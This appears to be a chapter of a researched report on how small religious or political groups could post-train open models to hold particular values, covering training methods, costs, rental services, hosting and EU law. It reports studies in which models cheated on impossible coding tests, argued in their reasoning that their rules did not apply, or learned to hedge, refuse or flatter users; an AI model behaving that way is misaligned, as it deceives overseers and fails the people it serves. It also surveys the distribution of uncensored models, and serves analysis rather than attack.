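*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the society's project. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open reasoning model, a written constitution with five rules. Three rules concerned honesty, harm and cheating on tests. The other two were preferences that the original model lacked, one for America and one for six cheeses that are more common in America than in Europe. The researchers trained the model in three stages.

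1. It read synthetic documents, written by a Claude model, that described the rules in various settings.
2. It learned by SFT from answers and reasoning that gpt-oss-20b itself had produced with the constitution in its prompt. The training copies left the constitution out, so the model had to learn to behave as though it were there.
3. It went through 60 steps of RL, in which another Claude model scored its answers against the constitution.

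Afterwards the models almost always chose the American company and the listed cheese, which the original model rarely did. When asked why, they gave reasons that matched the version of the constitution they had learned. Their scores for scientific knowledge and following instructions fell after the first stage but returned almost to the original level by the end. A small team was thus able to change a reasoning model's preferences with little lasting loss in the abilities the team measured.

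The new character didn't carry over well when the models worked as agents. They cheated less on short written tasks, but on programming tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, they cheated about as often as before. In a test of harmful behaviour by agents, two of the three versions did somewhat worse than the original and the third did about the same. This might not matter for a chatbot that answers moral questions, but a political party that wants an agent to search records and send messages would need to train the model on examples of an agent at work and test it on that work.

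Later RL can also weaken a model's values. When Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded harmful answers or cheating, the preference for America often weakened, although the new rewards had nothing to do with America. Models rewarded for harmful answers also learned to justify ignoring their rules. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the chain of thought included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for a model without the constitution. The society should therefore do any RL for general ability before it trains the values, or test the values again afterwards.

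### Evidence that a small change is enough

Much smaller interventions have also worked. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to take a modest, reliable payment over a gamble on a large one. They described this character in a list of 8 to 13 traits and used LoRA with only 960 open-ended prompts.

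The model being trained, the student, answered each prompt. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, had the description of the character in its prompt. Training minimised

E[log π_student(y|x) − log π_teacher(y|c,x)]

where c is the description and the student itself writes each answer y. If the student writes something that the teacher would hardly ever write, the difference is large, and training makes that answer less likely. Nobody has to write a model answer, and the student never has to imitate a stranger's prose.

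Both Gemma students ended up about as risk-averse as their teachers, but the Qwen students improved much less. The researchers also changed the form of the questions, for example by making the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best Qwen students chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on examples of the original test. On Gemma, the directly trained models did as well as the students or better. Traits worked better when written as statements about what the model is than as instructions for particular situations.

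As side effects, all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, and the largest Gemma turned down every borderline gamble it should have accepted. Risk aversion is also much simpler than a moral tradition, because Dhoot and colleagues could calculate the right answer to each test question from a formula.

Other studies suggest that the approach extends to broader characters and to politics. *Open Character Training* (2025) used LoRA and preference training on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model, given a written description of the character, produced the preferred answers, and the small model's ordinary answers were the rejected ones. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train models to reason their way to the recorded opinions of particular people or groups in American, European and Swiss politics.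 The results were competitive with strong alternatives, though some bias remained. A party with a long voting record could score answers against that record, except on questions it has never considered.

Poorly chosen rewards can teach a model unintended behavior. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tried to make a model treat opposing political requests alike. Rewarding balanced tone alone taught the model to hedge and refuse, and rewarding helpfulness alone taught it to endorse whatever the user asked for. Using both rewards together produced substantive answers that were fair to both sides.

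### How much memory the training takes

Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two hold the weight, two hold its gradient (the direction in which training should move it), and twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the updates. Huang and colleagues measured 414 to 430 gigabytes, or about 13 bytes per parameter, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model, so this estimate is roughly right.

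LoRA needs the full 16 bytes only for the small matrices it adds. The table assumes these make up 0.3 per cent of the model, as in Morris's experiment with gpt-oss. The table leaves out the working memory for the text, which grows with the length of the chain of thought.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per parameter | 128 GB | 512 GB | 44.8 TB |
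| LoRA, frozen weights at 2 bytes | 16.4 GB | 65.5 GB | 5.7 TB |
| LoRA, frozen weights at half a byte | 4.4 GB | 17.5 GB | 1.5 TB |

LoRA with compressed weights therefore cuts the memory needed by a factor of about 29. An 8-billion-parameter model then fits on a good home graphics card. Kimi K3 still needs 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $60 an hour to rent.

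For the largest models, memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Suppose the society fully fine-tuned R1 with three passes over 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so 60 million tokens and 37 billion active parameters come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that in about nine hours. But all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, and at 16 bytes per parameter the society would have to rent 135 processors to hold them.

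Compression can also undo the training, as it did with the smaller R1 1776. This may happen because fine-tuning often changes weights by less than the compressed format can represent. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that the 16-bit format rounded away some small updates during training. The society could reduce this risk by training its LoRA on the compressed weights its members will use.

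### Computing, data and skill

For models of up to about 32 billion parameters, computing is the smallest part of the cost. Huang and colleagues' longer run took about 15 minutes on eight processors. At $3 an hour per processor, that would cost roughly $6, so a hundred failed attempts would cost the society about $600. RL costs more, but Khursheed and colleagues needed only 60 steps of it for a 20-billion-parameter model.

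Data costs more, mainly because it has to be checked. The model can draft its own examples with church teaching in its prompt, which avoids most of the damage caused by training on text from other sources. Someone who knows the tradition then has to read the drafts, including the reasoning. At ten minutes each, 1,000 drafts would take a theologian 167 hours. This method also works only if the model can reason within the tradition when prompted. If it makes mistakes on unusual questions even with the documents in its prompt, training on its own answers will teach it the same mistakes.

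Skill is probably the scarcest of the three. The engineer has to choose rewards that the model can't satisfy by hedging, notice if the model gets worse at mathematics or at acting as an agent, and test the exact file that members will use. Perplexity, which had far more staff than the society, deployed a compressed model without noticing that some of the censorship had come back. Published recipes and training services can supply some of this skill.

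Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would be harder. The society might be able to raise $60 an hour for a few days, but its engineer would also have to keep the model running across 20 processors and diagnose failures that few people have seen. Naseh and colleagues considered retraining R1, which is a quarter of K3's size, beyond the resources of academic researchers. Their assessment is too pessimistic for a short LoRA run but fair for full fine-tuning. For now, the society would do better to retrain a model of about 30 billion parameters and spend the money it saves on the theologian's time.

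## Open post-training recipes and rented training tools

The Catholic society's engineer can start from a published training recipe. Ai2 has released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models, and companies such as Thinking Machines Lab rent out the processors and software for training. But Ai2 designed its recipe mainly to improve mathematics, programming and instruction-following, so the society would have to adapt it to teach values.

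### Ai2's recipe for a reasoning model

The recipe grew out of Tülu 3, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 published in 2024. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Tülu 3 had three stages: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule, rather than a learned scoring model, checks each answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same practices to Ai2's previous generation of models. *Olmo 3* keeps the three stages but changes the data. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ai2 did the following.

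1. SFT. Ai2 collected 2.25 million examples, a third of them from one set of mathematics problems. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers in mathematics, code and instruction-following. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the replies to conversational prompts and to prompts about safety.
2. Preference training. Ai2 made 200,000 pairs of answers. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer in each pair, and a much weaker Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the rejected one.
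3. RL. The model practised on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked its answers in mathematics, code and instruction-following. In general chat, which supplied a fifth of the prompts, Qwen3 32B scored each answer from 0 to 1.

In the second stage, DPO minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))])

where y_c is the preferred answer to question x, y_r is the rejected one, π_ref is the model before this stage, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to π_ref. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from the difference between them. When Ai2 simply fine-tuned an early 7-billion-parameter model on the preferred answers, its average on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When it trained the same model on the pairs, the average rose to 72.9.

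Ai2's pairs differ mainly in competence, because a large model wrote one answer and a tiny model wrote the other. The society would need pairs in which both answers are equally competent but only one reasons from church teaching.

### Where values enter the recipe

Several of Ai2's choices affect Olmo's values, though Ai2 wasn't trying to give the model a philosophy. The SFT data includes about 86,000 safety examples, 83,000 ordinary conversations, and 290 examples that teach the model its identity. Ai2 also discarded examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", a sensible precaution because Chinese models had written so many of the answers. Qwen3's judgement affected both the preference stage and the chat part of the RL. Ai2's staff also asked the candidate models a set of informal test questions before choosing among them.

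The safety examples and conversations, which the society would most need to replace, make up only 7.5 per cent of the SFT data.

The RL stage can also change a model's behaviour in ways that its rewards don't directly target. When Ai2 continued the RL for another three weeks to make Olmo 3.1, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although Ai2's list of RL prompts has no safety category. The chat judge may have rewarded cautious answers, or better instruction-following may have helped. Such side effects are another reason to test a model's values after the last stage. *Represented but misread* lists a different order for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, which went through SFT, RL, DPO and then a separate alignment stage. That order would probably suit the society better, because it puts most of the work on values after the RL.

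### What it costs to repeat

*Olmo 3* reports that training the 32-billion-parameter model, including pretraining, took 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, and much of that time was spent trying different settings, evaluating the results and recovering from crashes. Based on Ai2's running times, a group that copied its final settings and ran the three post-training stages once would need roughly 37,000 processor-hours, or $75,000 at the same price. The extra three weeks of RL for Olmo 3.1 would add about $226,000.

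During reinforcement learning, Olmo's trial answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and Ai2 used about five times as much computing to generate them as to train the model on them.

Outsiders have already reused the recipe on a smaller scale. *WildTrace* (2026) ran SFT, DPO and RL on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using eight processors for the DPO. It started the DPO and RL from Ai2's own checkpoints, so it repeated each stage separately rather than in sequence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the SFT and DPO stages of the version for ordinary chat, using 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO, but left out the RL. A university or a large diocese could manage a full run at 32 billion parameters, but a society with a few hundred members would find it hard.

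### Training values when no program can check the answer

For moral questions, trainers can write a constitution and have another model judge answers against it, as Khursheed and colleagues did with gpt-oss-20b. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI.

In RL, a judge model reads the constitution, a question and several answers that the model in training has written. It gives each answer a score r. In the version of RL that Ai2 uses, the advantage of answer i is

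A_i = r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

where G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose four answers about lying to a dying patient score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and doesn't push the second in either direction. If all four get the same score, Ai2's software discards the group because there is nothing to learn from it. A judge that can't distinguish an argument from natural law from a vague appeal to dignity will therefore teach the model little about the difference.

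A constitution can also be used to make preference pairs. In *Open Character Training*, Sharan Maiya and three colleagues wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, followed each constitution to write the preferred answers for DPO.

The small model then produced more training data about its new character. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, one of which was to write a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on all 12,000 transcripts, hoping to teach it details of the character that were not in the constitution.

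To test how well the character lasted, the researchers had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continue it. They then used a separate classifier to try to identify the intended character. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for versions trained without the self-generated data. This is encouraging for the society, which needs a model that stays in character beyond its first answer.

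The researchers report little or no loss of general ability, except in a deliberately malicious character. Most of their scores support this, but Qwen did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its score fell from 54.7 to below 48 for both benign characters they tested, a drop several times the margin of error.

The method mostly changed how the models spoke, which is a bigger limitation for the society. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own voice. Only three of the eleven characters were directly about values. Later experiments with written characters, such as those on risk aversion and American cheese, did change what models chose, but those choices were much simpler than the ones in moral theology.

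### Whose values the judge applies

The values a judge model learned in training affect its judgments, even when it is given a constitution. In *Open Character Training*, GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred answers and also judged which traits the trained models expressed and which replies were more coherent. The paper acknowledges that using models as judges may introduce "bias and circularity", and recommends human raters and additional judges. The conversation test used a different model as its classifier, so that result is less vulnerable to this problem.

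Even a slight bias in the judge can matter in RL, because the advantage depends on small differences in score within a group of answers. Suppose the judge gives 0.7 to two answers that state church teaching plainly and 0.8 to two that add a paragraph on other points of view. All four scores are high, but the mean is 0.75, so training makes the plain answers less likely and the hedged ones more likely. Repeated over thousands of questions, this could leave the society with a model that hedges more than the one it started with.

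Giving the judge a reference answer approved by a theologian should help, because the judge would compare the model's answer with that text and rely less on its own biases. Ai2 already uses reference answers for some chat questions. The theologian could also choose the more faithful answer in 200 pairs and compare those choices with the judge's. If they agreed 80 per cent of the time, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The disagreements would be more useful than the percentage, especially if they were concentrated in one subject, such as sexual ethics.

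Sceptics can also object, with some justification, that a recipe tuned for mathematics and code won't work for values. The formulas work with any preferences or scores, but Ai2 chose its data mixture and training settings largely by benchmark results, which are a poor guide to whether a model will stay faithful under pressure. For example, Ai2 left out the usual penalty on divergence from the starting model to allow larger updates, while Maiya's team included one for stability. The society might prefer to keep the penalty, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget more the further training moves them from their starting point. Nobody seems to have compared the two choices when training a model on a moral tradition.

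### Two well-funded examples

Nous Research and Prime Intellect have shown that outsiders can post-train much larger models. Both support open AI and share their work, but they are companies with investors. Nous raised about $50 million in 2025.

Nous built the largest version of Hermes 4 from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Teknium and colleagues trained the Hermes 4 models on both reasoning problems and general instructions so that the models could answer with or without a chain of thought. A later version, Hermes 4.3, starts from a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model, which is closer to the size the society could manage.

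Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. The company used 512 processors for about two months, which would cost roughly $2.2 million at three dollars per processor per hour. The society can't afford that, but it can use the software. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes prime-rl, which coordinates RL across many machines, and Verifiers, a library for writing tasks and the rules that score them. People can share these tasks on a site called the Environments Hub. If the society shared its moral questions and its judge's instructions in this format, Catholic groups elsewhere could use them to train other models without each paying a theologian to write new ones.

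### Renting the training

Thinking Machines Lab sells a training service called Tinker. The customer supplies the data and writes the training program, and Tinker does the heavy computation on its own processors. It trains LoRAs rather than all of a model's weights. When the service became generally available in December 2025, the company added the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 and a tool for trying out a model during training, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

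By late 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed an even larger model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table gives some of its prices per million tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Generating answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $5.60 | $4.10 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $4.68 | $5.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $12.15 | $14.58 |
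| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $25.00 | $32.00 |

Inkling, the company's own open-weight model, is 36 times as large as Qwen3.8-27B but costs only a little more to train. The prices depend more on how many parameters a model uses for each token than on its total size, and Inkling uses 41 billion per token, while Qwen uses all 27 billion of its parameters.

These prices weaken the argument that only well-funded teams can retrain the largest models. Tinker charges only for the tokens it processes, so the society wouldn't need to rent 20 processors by the hour or keep them running.

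Tinker's list of models includes no Olmo, Apertus, Gemma or Mistral models, so the society couldn't use the service to train a model whose pretraining data it had inspected. Only two models on the list are base models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters. In June 2026 the company retired 19 models at once, including every Llama model on the list and the base version of DeepSeek V3.1. A LoRA works only with the model it was trained on, so customers who had trained one for a retired model had to move to another service or start again with a different model.

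Other developers' models influenced Inkling too. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

### The provider as gatekeeper

Anyone who rents training tools has to follow the provider's rules. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* forbid uses that promote hatred or that may be "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)". The company may review customers' data and activity, remove any model from the service, and end the agreement at any time for any reason with written notice. After the agreement ends, a customer has 30 days to download its work, unless the company ended the agreement because the customer broke the rules.

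The company could apply these terms to a society that teaches that homosexual acts are sinful, or to a party that wants to stop immigration. No such case seems to be public, and the wording may just be a legal precaution. But a group with unpopular views would depend on the company's continued tolerance, so its engineer should download the LoRA after every successful run. The right to download is itself a little uncertain for new models, because the terms define downloadable weights as those of certain models that existed when the terms were last updated, in January 2026. Read literally, that excludes Kimi K3.1 Pro.

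The terms also forbid customers from uploading sensitive categories of personal information, which under European law include religious beliefs and political opinions. Personal questions like those Longbeard's users asked would be excellent training material, but a European society would have to either remove anything that could identify the people who asked them or write its own questions.

Inkling is also subject to Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the weights and any modified version even after a customer downloads them. The policy bans content that promotes discrimination, and it bans false claims about scientific consensus that could harm the public. The company can change the policy, and treats continued use as acceptance. Models under the Apache 2.0 licence carry no such restrictions, so the society would be wiser to start from one of those.

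If a provider refused the society, its engineer could rent ordinary processors and run open software such as prime-rl. This would be fairly easy for a model with 27 billion parameters and very hard for one with 2.8 trillion, so the provider has the most power over customers who want the strongest models.

### What the society's project would cost

The estimate below compares Qwen3.8-27B with Kimi K3.1 Pro at Tinker's prices. It assumes the following.

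- The model drafts four answers to each of 3,000 questions, with 5,000 tokens of church documents in the prompt. The society trains on the best draft for each question, with three passes through the data.
- RL runs for 100 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question.
- Answers average 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning.
- An untrained copy of the same model acts as judge. For each answer it reads 4,000 tokens and writes 300.
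- The engineer needs ten complete attempts.
- A theologian spends 40 hours on the constitution, 167 hours checking 1,000 drafts and 125 hours testing the results, at $50 an hour.
- The engineer works 500 hours on the smaller model or 1,000 on the larger one, at $80 an hour.

| Cost | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ten training attempts | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| Engineer | $40,000 | $80,000 |
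| Theologian | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Total | $72,000 | $187,000 |

For a society with 300 members, this comes to $240 or about $620 per member. If the engineer and the theologian volunteered, the smaller project would cost $50 per member.

The working hours are guesses, and the cost depends heavily on the length of the answers. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, as Olmo's did during RL, the training attempts would cost more than four times as much, or about $370,000 for Kimi. The society could save money by testing its data on the smaller model first. The estimate also assumes that a LoRA is enough to teach the tradition, which nobody has shown for a model of either size. A libertarian institute with a short list of principles might need less data, while a party that wanted its model to act as an agent would also need to build and test tasks for that.

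Running the finished model could cost more than training it. If 300 members each asked ten questions a week, Kimi would generate about 312 million tokens a year, which would cost $7,800 at Tinker's price for generating answers. But Tinker's dedicated service for running models is still in beta and covers only the Inkling family. If no company would host the society's version and charge by the token, the society would have to rent about 20 processors around the clock, for roughly $526,000 a year. A compressed copy of the 27-billion-parameter model would fit on one good graphics card, which the society could buy and keep in its office.

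## Where modified models are hosted and who can cut them off

If the Catholic society keeps its 27-billion-parameter model on a computer in its office, no company can switch it off. Once the society wants Catholics elsewhere to use the model too, it depends on someone else's site to host the file, which has to be in a format that ordinary computers can run.

Several people or companies usually handle a modified model before it reaches a user. The maker uploads the full weights, most often to Hugging Face. Somebody else, often someone the maker doesn't know, compresses them and posts the smaller copy. A registry, a catalogue of ready-to-run models, may list that copy so that a person at home can install it with one command. Programmers build chatbots and other applications with the model. A company may also run it on its own processors and charge for the answers.

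| Step | Who can refuse | What a user can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Upload of the full weights | The hosting site; the original developer, through a copyright claim | Get the file from another site or directly from the maker |
| Compression | The people who make compressed copies; the hosting site | Compress the weights at home |
| Registry | The registry's owner | Install the file by hand |
| Application | The site that hosts the code | Use another application |
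| Paid service | The service, its cloud supplier or its card processor | Find another service or rent processors |

Someone with a small model on disk can get around most of these refusals with a little effort, but someone who relies on a paid service has to find another company willing to run the same model.

### Who makes the copies

The best evidence about this chain concerns models modified to remove their refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 made copies, but only 24 per cent of the accounts that made originals also made copies. The study found no sign that the two groups coordinate. Most accounts that made originals (61 per cent) had published only one, while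 three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies.

The largest of those three accounts takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussion threads. The second chose models by searching for words associated with uncensoring. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of all sorts, only 6 per cent of them uncensored. The society could therefore ask the largest account to compress its model, and the third might do so without being asked.

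10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other registries. It also describes copying as the most concentrated stage of distribution, where action against a few accounts would affect many models. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence for the first is weaker than it looks.

Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but one maker's 192 originals accounted for about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two, and some presumably had none. A model that teaches the doctrine of a small church could easily disappear along with its maker's account.

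Copies of a model in several accounts on one site are also less safe than the same number of copies on separate sites. Suppose each of three copies has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three disappear in the same year is 1 in 8,000. But if all three are on Hugging Face and the company bans the model, they will all disappear on the same day.

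The second-largest copier's profile and its 936 copies, 11 per cent of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't explain whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. It asserts that the models continue to circulate, but doesn't report how many of the 936 copies people could still download elsewhere. Anyone with the original weights can compress them again, so losing a copier probably inconveniences users only until somebody else sets up a similar automated system.

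Making a model less convenient to get can still greatly reduce its use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. The instructions for 43 per cent of them mentioned one registry of models for home computers, while 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of models powered 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because that registry offered it by default. If a registry dropped a model, the file would still exist, but the model would lose many of its users.

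These findings apply less well to models with a particular doctrine. 10a Labs searched for words associated with uncensoring, so it probably missed models whose makers call them "scholastic" or "Marxist" and never mention censorship. It also didn't check GPT-5's sorting of the results against human judgements. Models with a particular doctrine would have fewer potential users, so strangers would have less reason to copy them, though a church or party can send the file to its own members.

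### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's published rules don't seem to forbid removing a model's refusals or giving it a political or religious outlook. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company wrote that open development lets many people work on AI that "reflects their needs and values".

The content policy bans material "promoting discrimination or hate speech", according to the text quoted in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. The policy also covers harassment, terrorist content, the glorification of violence, and sexual content that involves minors or was made without consent. As with Thinking Machines' terms, the discrimination clause is the most likely to affect groups with unpopular views. It is easier to apply to a post than to a model, because a model outputs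 a view only when somebody prompts it.

Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate material outside its listed categories as machine learning develops, and ConductAtlas points out that it hasn't set criteria for doing so. Another clause forbids "excessive or irrelevant data" but, as ConductAtlas notes, doesn't define "excessive". The company could apply that clause to an account with tens of thousands of compressed models, whatever their content.

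Hugging Face's penalties include removing the material and suspending the account. A user who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute-settlement body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, so the society would probably hear of an objection early. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred users and makers to settle disputes between themselves and would intervene "only when necessary".

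Hugging Face has left up a lot of material that its own rules forbid. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. A year later, the European non-profit AI Forensics asked the nine leading image-editing tools on the site to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Only 3 per cent of the hosted applications it audited showed any sign of checking their output.

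One removal from late 2023 is more troubling for people who customize models' political views. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face took down several models that imitated Xi singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. A co-founder who removed one of them said that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of the underlying software, and that the site's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. The Chinese government had recently blocked Hugging Face, so people suspected that the company was trying to please it. But these models imitated a real person's voice, so the case is weak evidence of how Hugging Face would treat a text model with political opinions. Given the whole record, the society has more reason to worry about an arbitrary decision by one employee than about a campaign against religious models.

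Pressure to enforce the rules is growing. After the AI Forensics study, France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer* (Loupia, 2026). AI Forensics then built a prototype that tests the site's applications and automatically flags those that can produce such images. A host could test text models similarly, by asking each new upload a fixed set of questions. If the test covered hate speech, the results for a religious or political model would depend on who wrote the questions.

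For now, a moderator often has little information about a model beyond its maker's description. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models on Hugging Face had no description page, and that half of the existing pages had fewer than about 240 words. GitHub judges an AI project partly by its documentation, its marketing and the sites it links to, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. A clear description of the model's purpose would therefore give the society some protection against a hasty decision.

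### The sale to Nvidia

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. He didn't mention the site's content policy, which is dated April 2025. ConductAtlas had recorded no changes to it as of its last capture on 21 October.

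Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet, so the site's unchanged rules are poor evidence of what Nvidia will do as its owner. The sale needs regulators' approval, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang, whose resignation in November worried supporters of American open models, returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 1 December.

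Officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They are concerned with competition, but control of Hugging Face would also let Nvidia decide which modified models most people can easily find.

Nvidia benefits when people run many different models, because they need chips to run them. It also sells to governments and large companies, so a scandal over material on the site could hurt it more than it would have hurt an independent Hugging Face. The most likely result is stricter enforcement against sexual images and malicious software. Enforcement might then extend to models with their refusals removed, since 10a Labs judged a quarter of the applications it found to be malicious by design.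 A model that keeps its refusals about crime and differs only in its moral theology would be an unlikely target, so the society has a practical reason not to remove more refusals than it needs to.

### What happened to Civitai

A site may lose the income it needs to host a model even if its owner wants to keep it. Civitai, a large site for sharing image-generating models, earned money by selling memberships and a currency that users spent on making pictures. In May 2025 it banned some kinds of adult content and restricted depictions of real people at the request of its card processor. The processor withdrew anyway, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai said in an update to *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor left a day earlier than expected. Users could no longer buy the currency or start a membership until Civitai found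 another way to take payments.

Civitai then began removing every model of a real person, including models that made innocent pictures. It said in *Policy Update* (2025) that it had to do this to continue talking to specialist payment companies. By October it was accepting cards again on a separate site without adult content (Civitai, 2025). In the meantime, similar pressure had led Tensor.Art, another image-model site, to restrict pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

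A payment company can change a host's rules within weeks, and the new rules can cover far more than the material that prompted them. But the company couldn't keep the models offline, because Civitai's users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and re-uploaded the banned models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them in July.

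Text models are less exposed to this kind of pressure. The payment companies objected to sexual images and depictions of real people, and there seems to be no public case of a processor dropping a host because of a text model's opinions. If the society gives its model away, it doesn't need a card processor. In August 2025, President Trump ordered American regulators to identify financial institutions that had refused customers over their political or religious beliefs. The order gives such customers some protection while it stands, though it may not cover every company that handles card payments.

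A group that uses a paid service for text could still lose access because of images that other customers generate. Venice.ai, for example, sells uncensored text models and sexually explicit image generators through the same marketplace, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. If its card processor objected to the images, customers who only wanted text might have no way to pay.

Since 2025, pressure on image models has increasingly come from governments. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* links the AI Forensics study to moves in the European Union and Britain to ban apps that undress people in photographs.

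### What the law requires

In Europe, a group that modifies a model can take on some of the legal duties of the company that made it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original counts as a model with systemic risk. The modifier then has to document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but only for its own modification. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

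For the society, one 100-step RL run on Qwen3.8-27B would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, including those needed to write and judge the answers, which is roughly 800 times less than the lowest limit. Cursor would presumably be over the limit, because it used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into the base model. The guideline therefore affects well-funded companies and hardly affects groups that customize values on a small budget.

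Anyone who publishes a derivative must also respect the original model's licence. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives drift towards permissive licences, which can get their makers into trouble because a maker can't cancel the original licence's conditions. The original developer could send Hugging Face a copyright notice asking it to remove the derivative. If the maker formally objects, the developer has 14 American business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights at all, but a small society would probably give in rather than test the question in court. Starting from a base model under the Apache 2.0 licence avoids most of this risk.

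Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it has to act quickly once it finds out. It must also tell users why it removed their material, which gives a European society some protection against arbitrary removal. But the Act also encourages a cautious host to remove anything that might be illegal, since keeping a doubtful model could harm the host more than losing one user.

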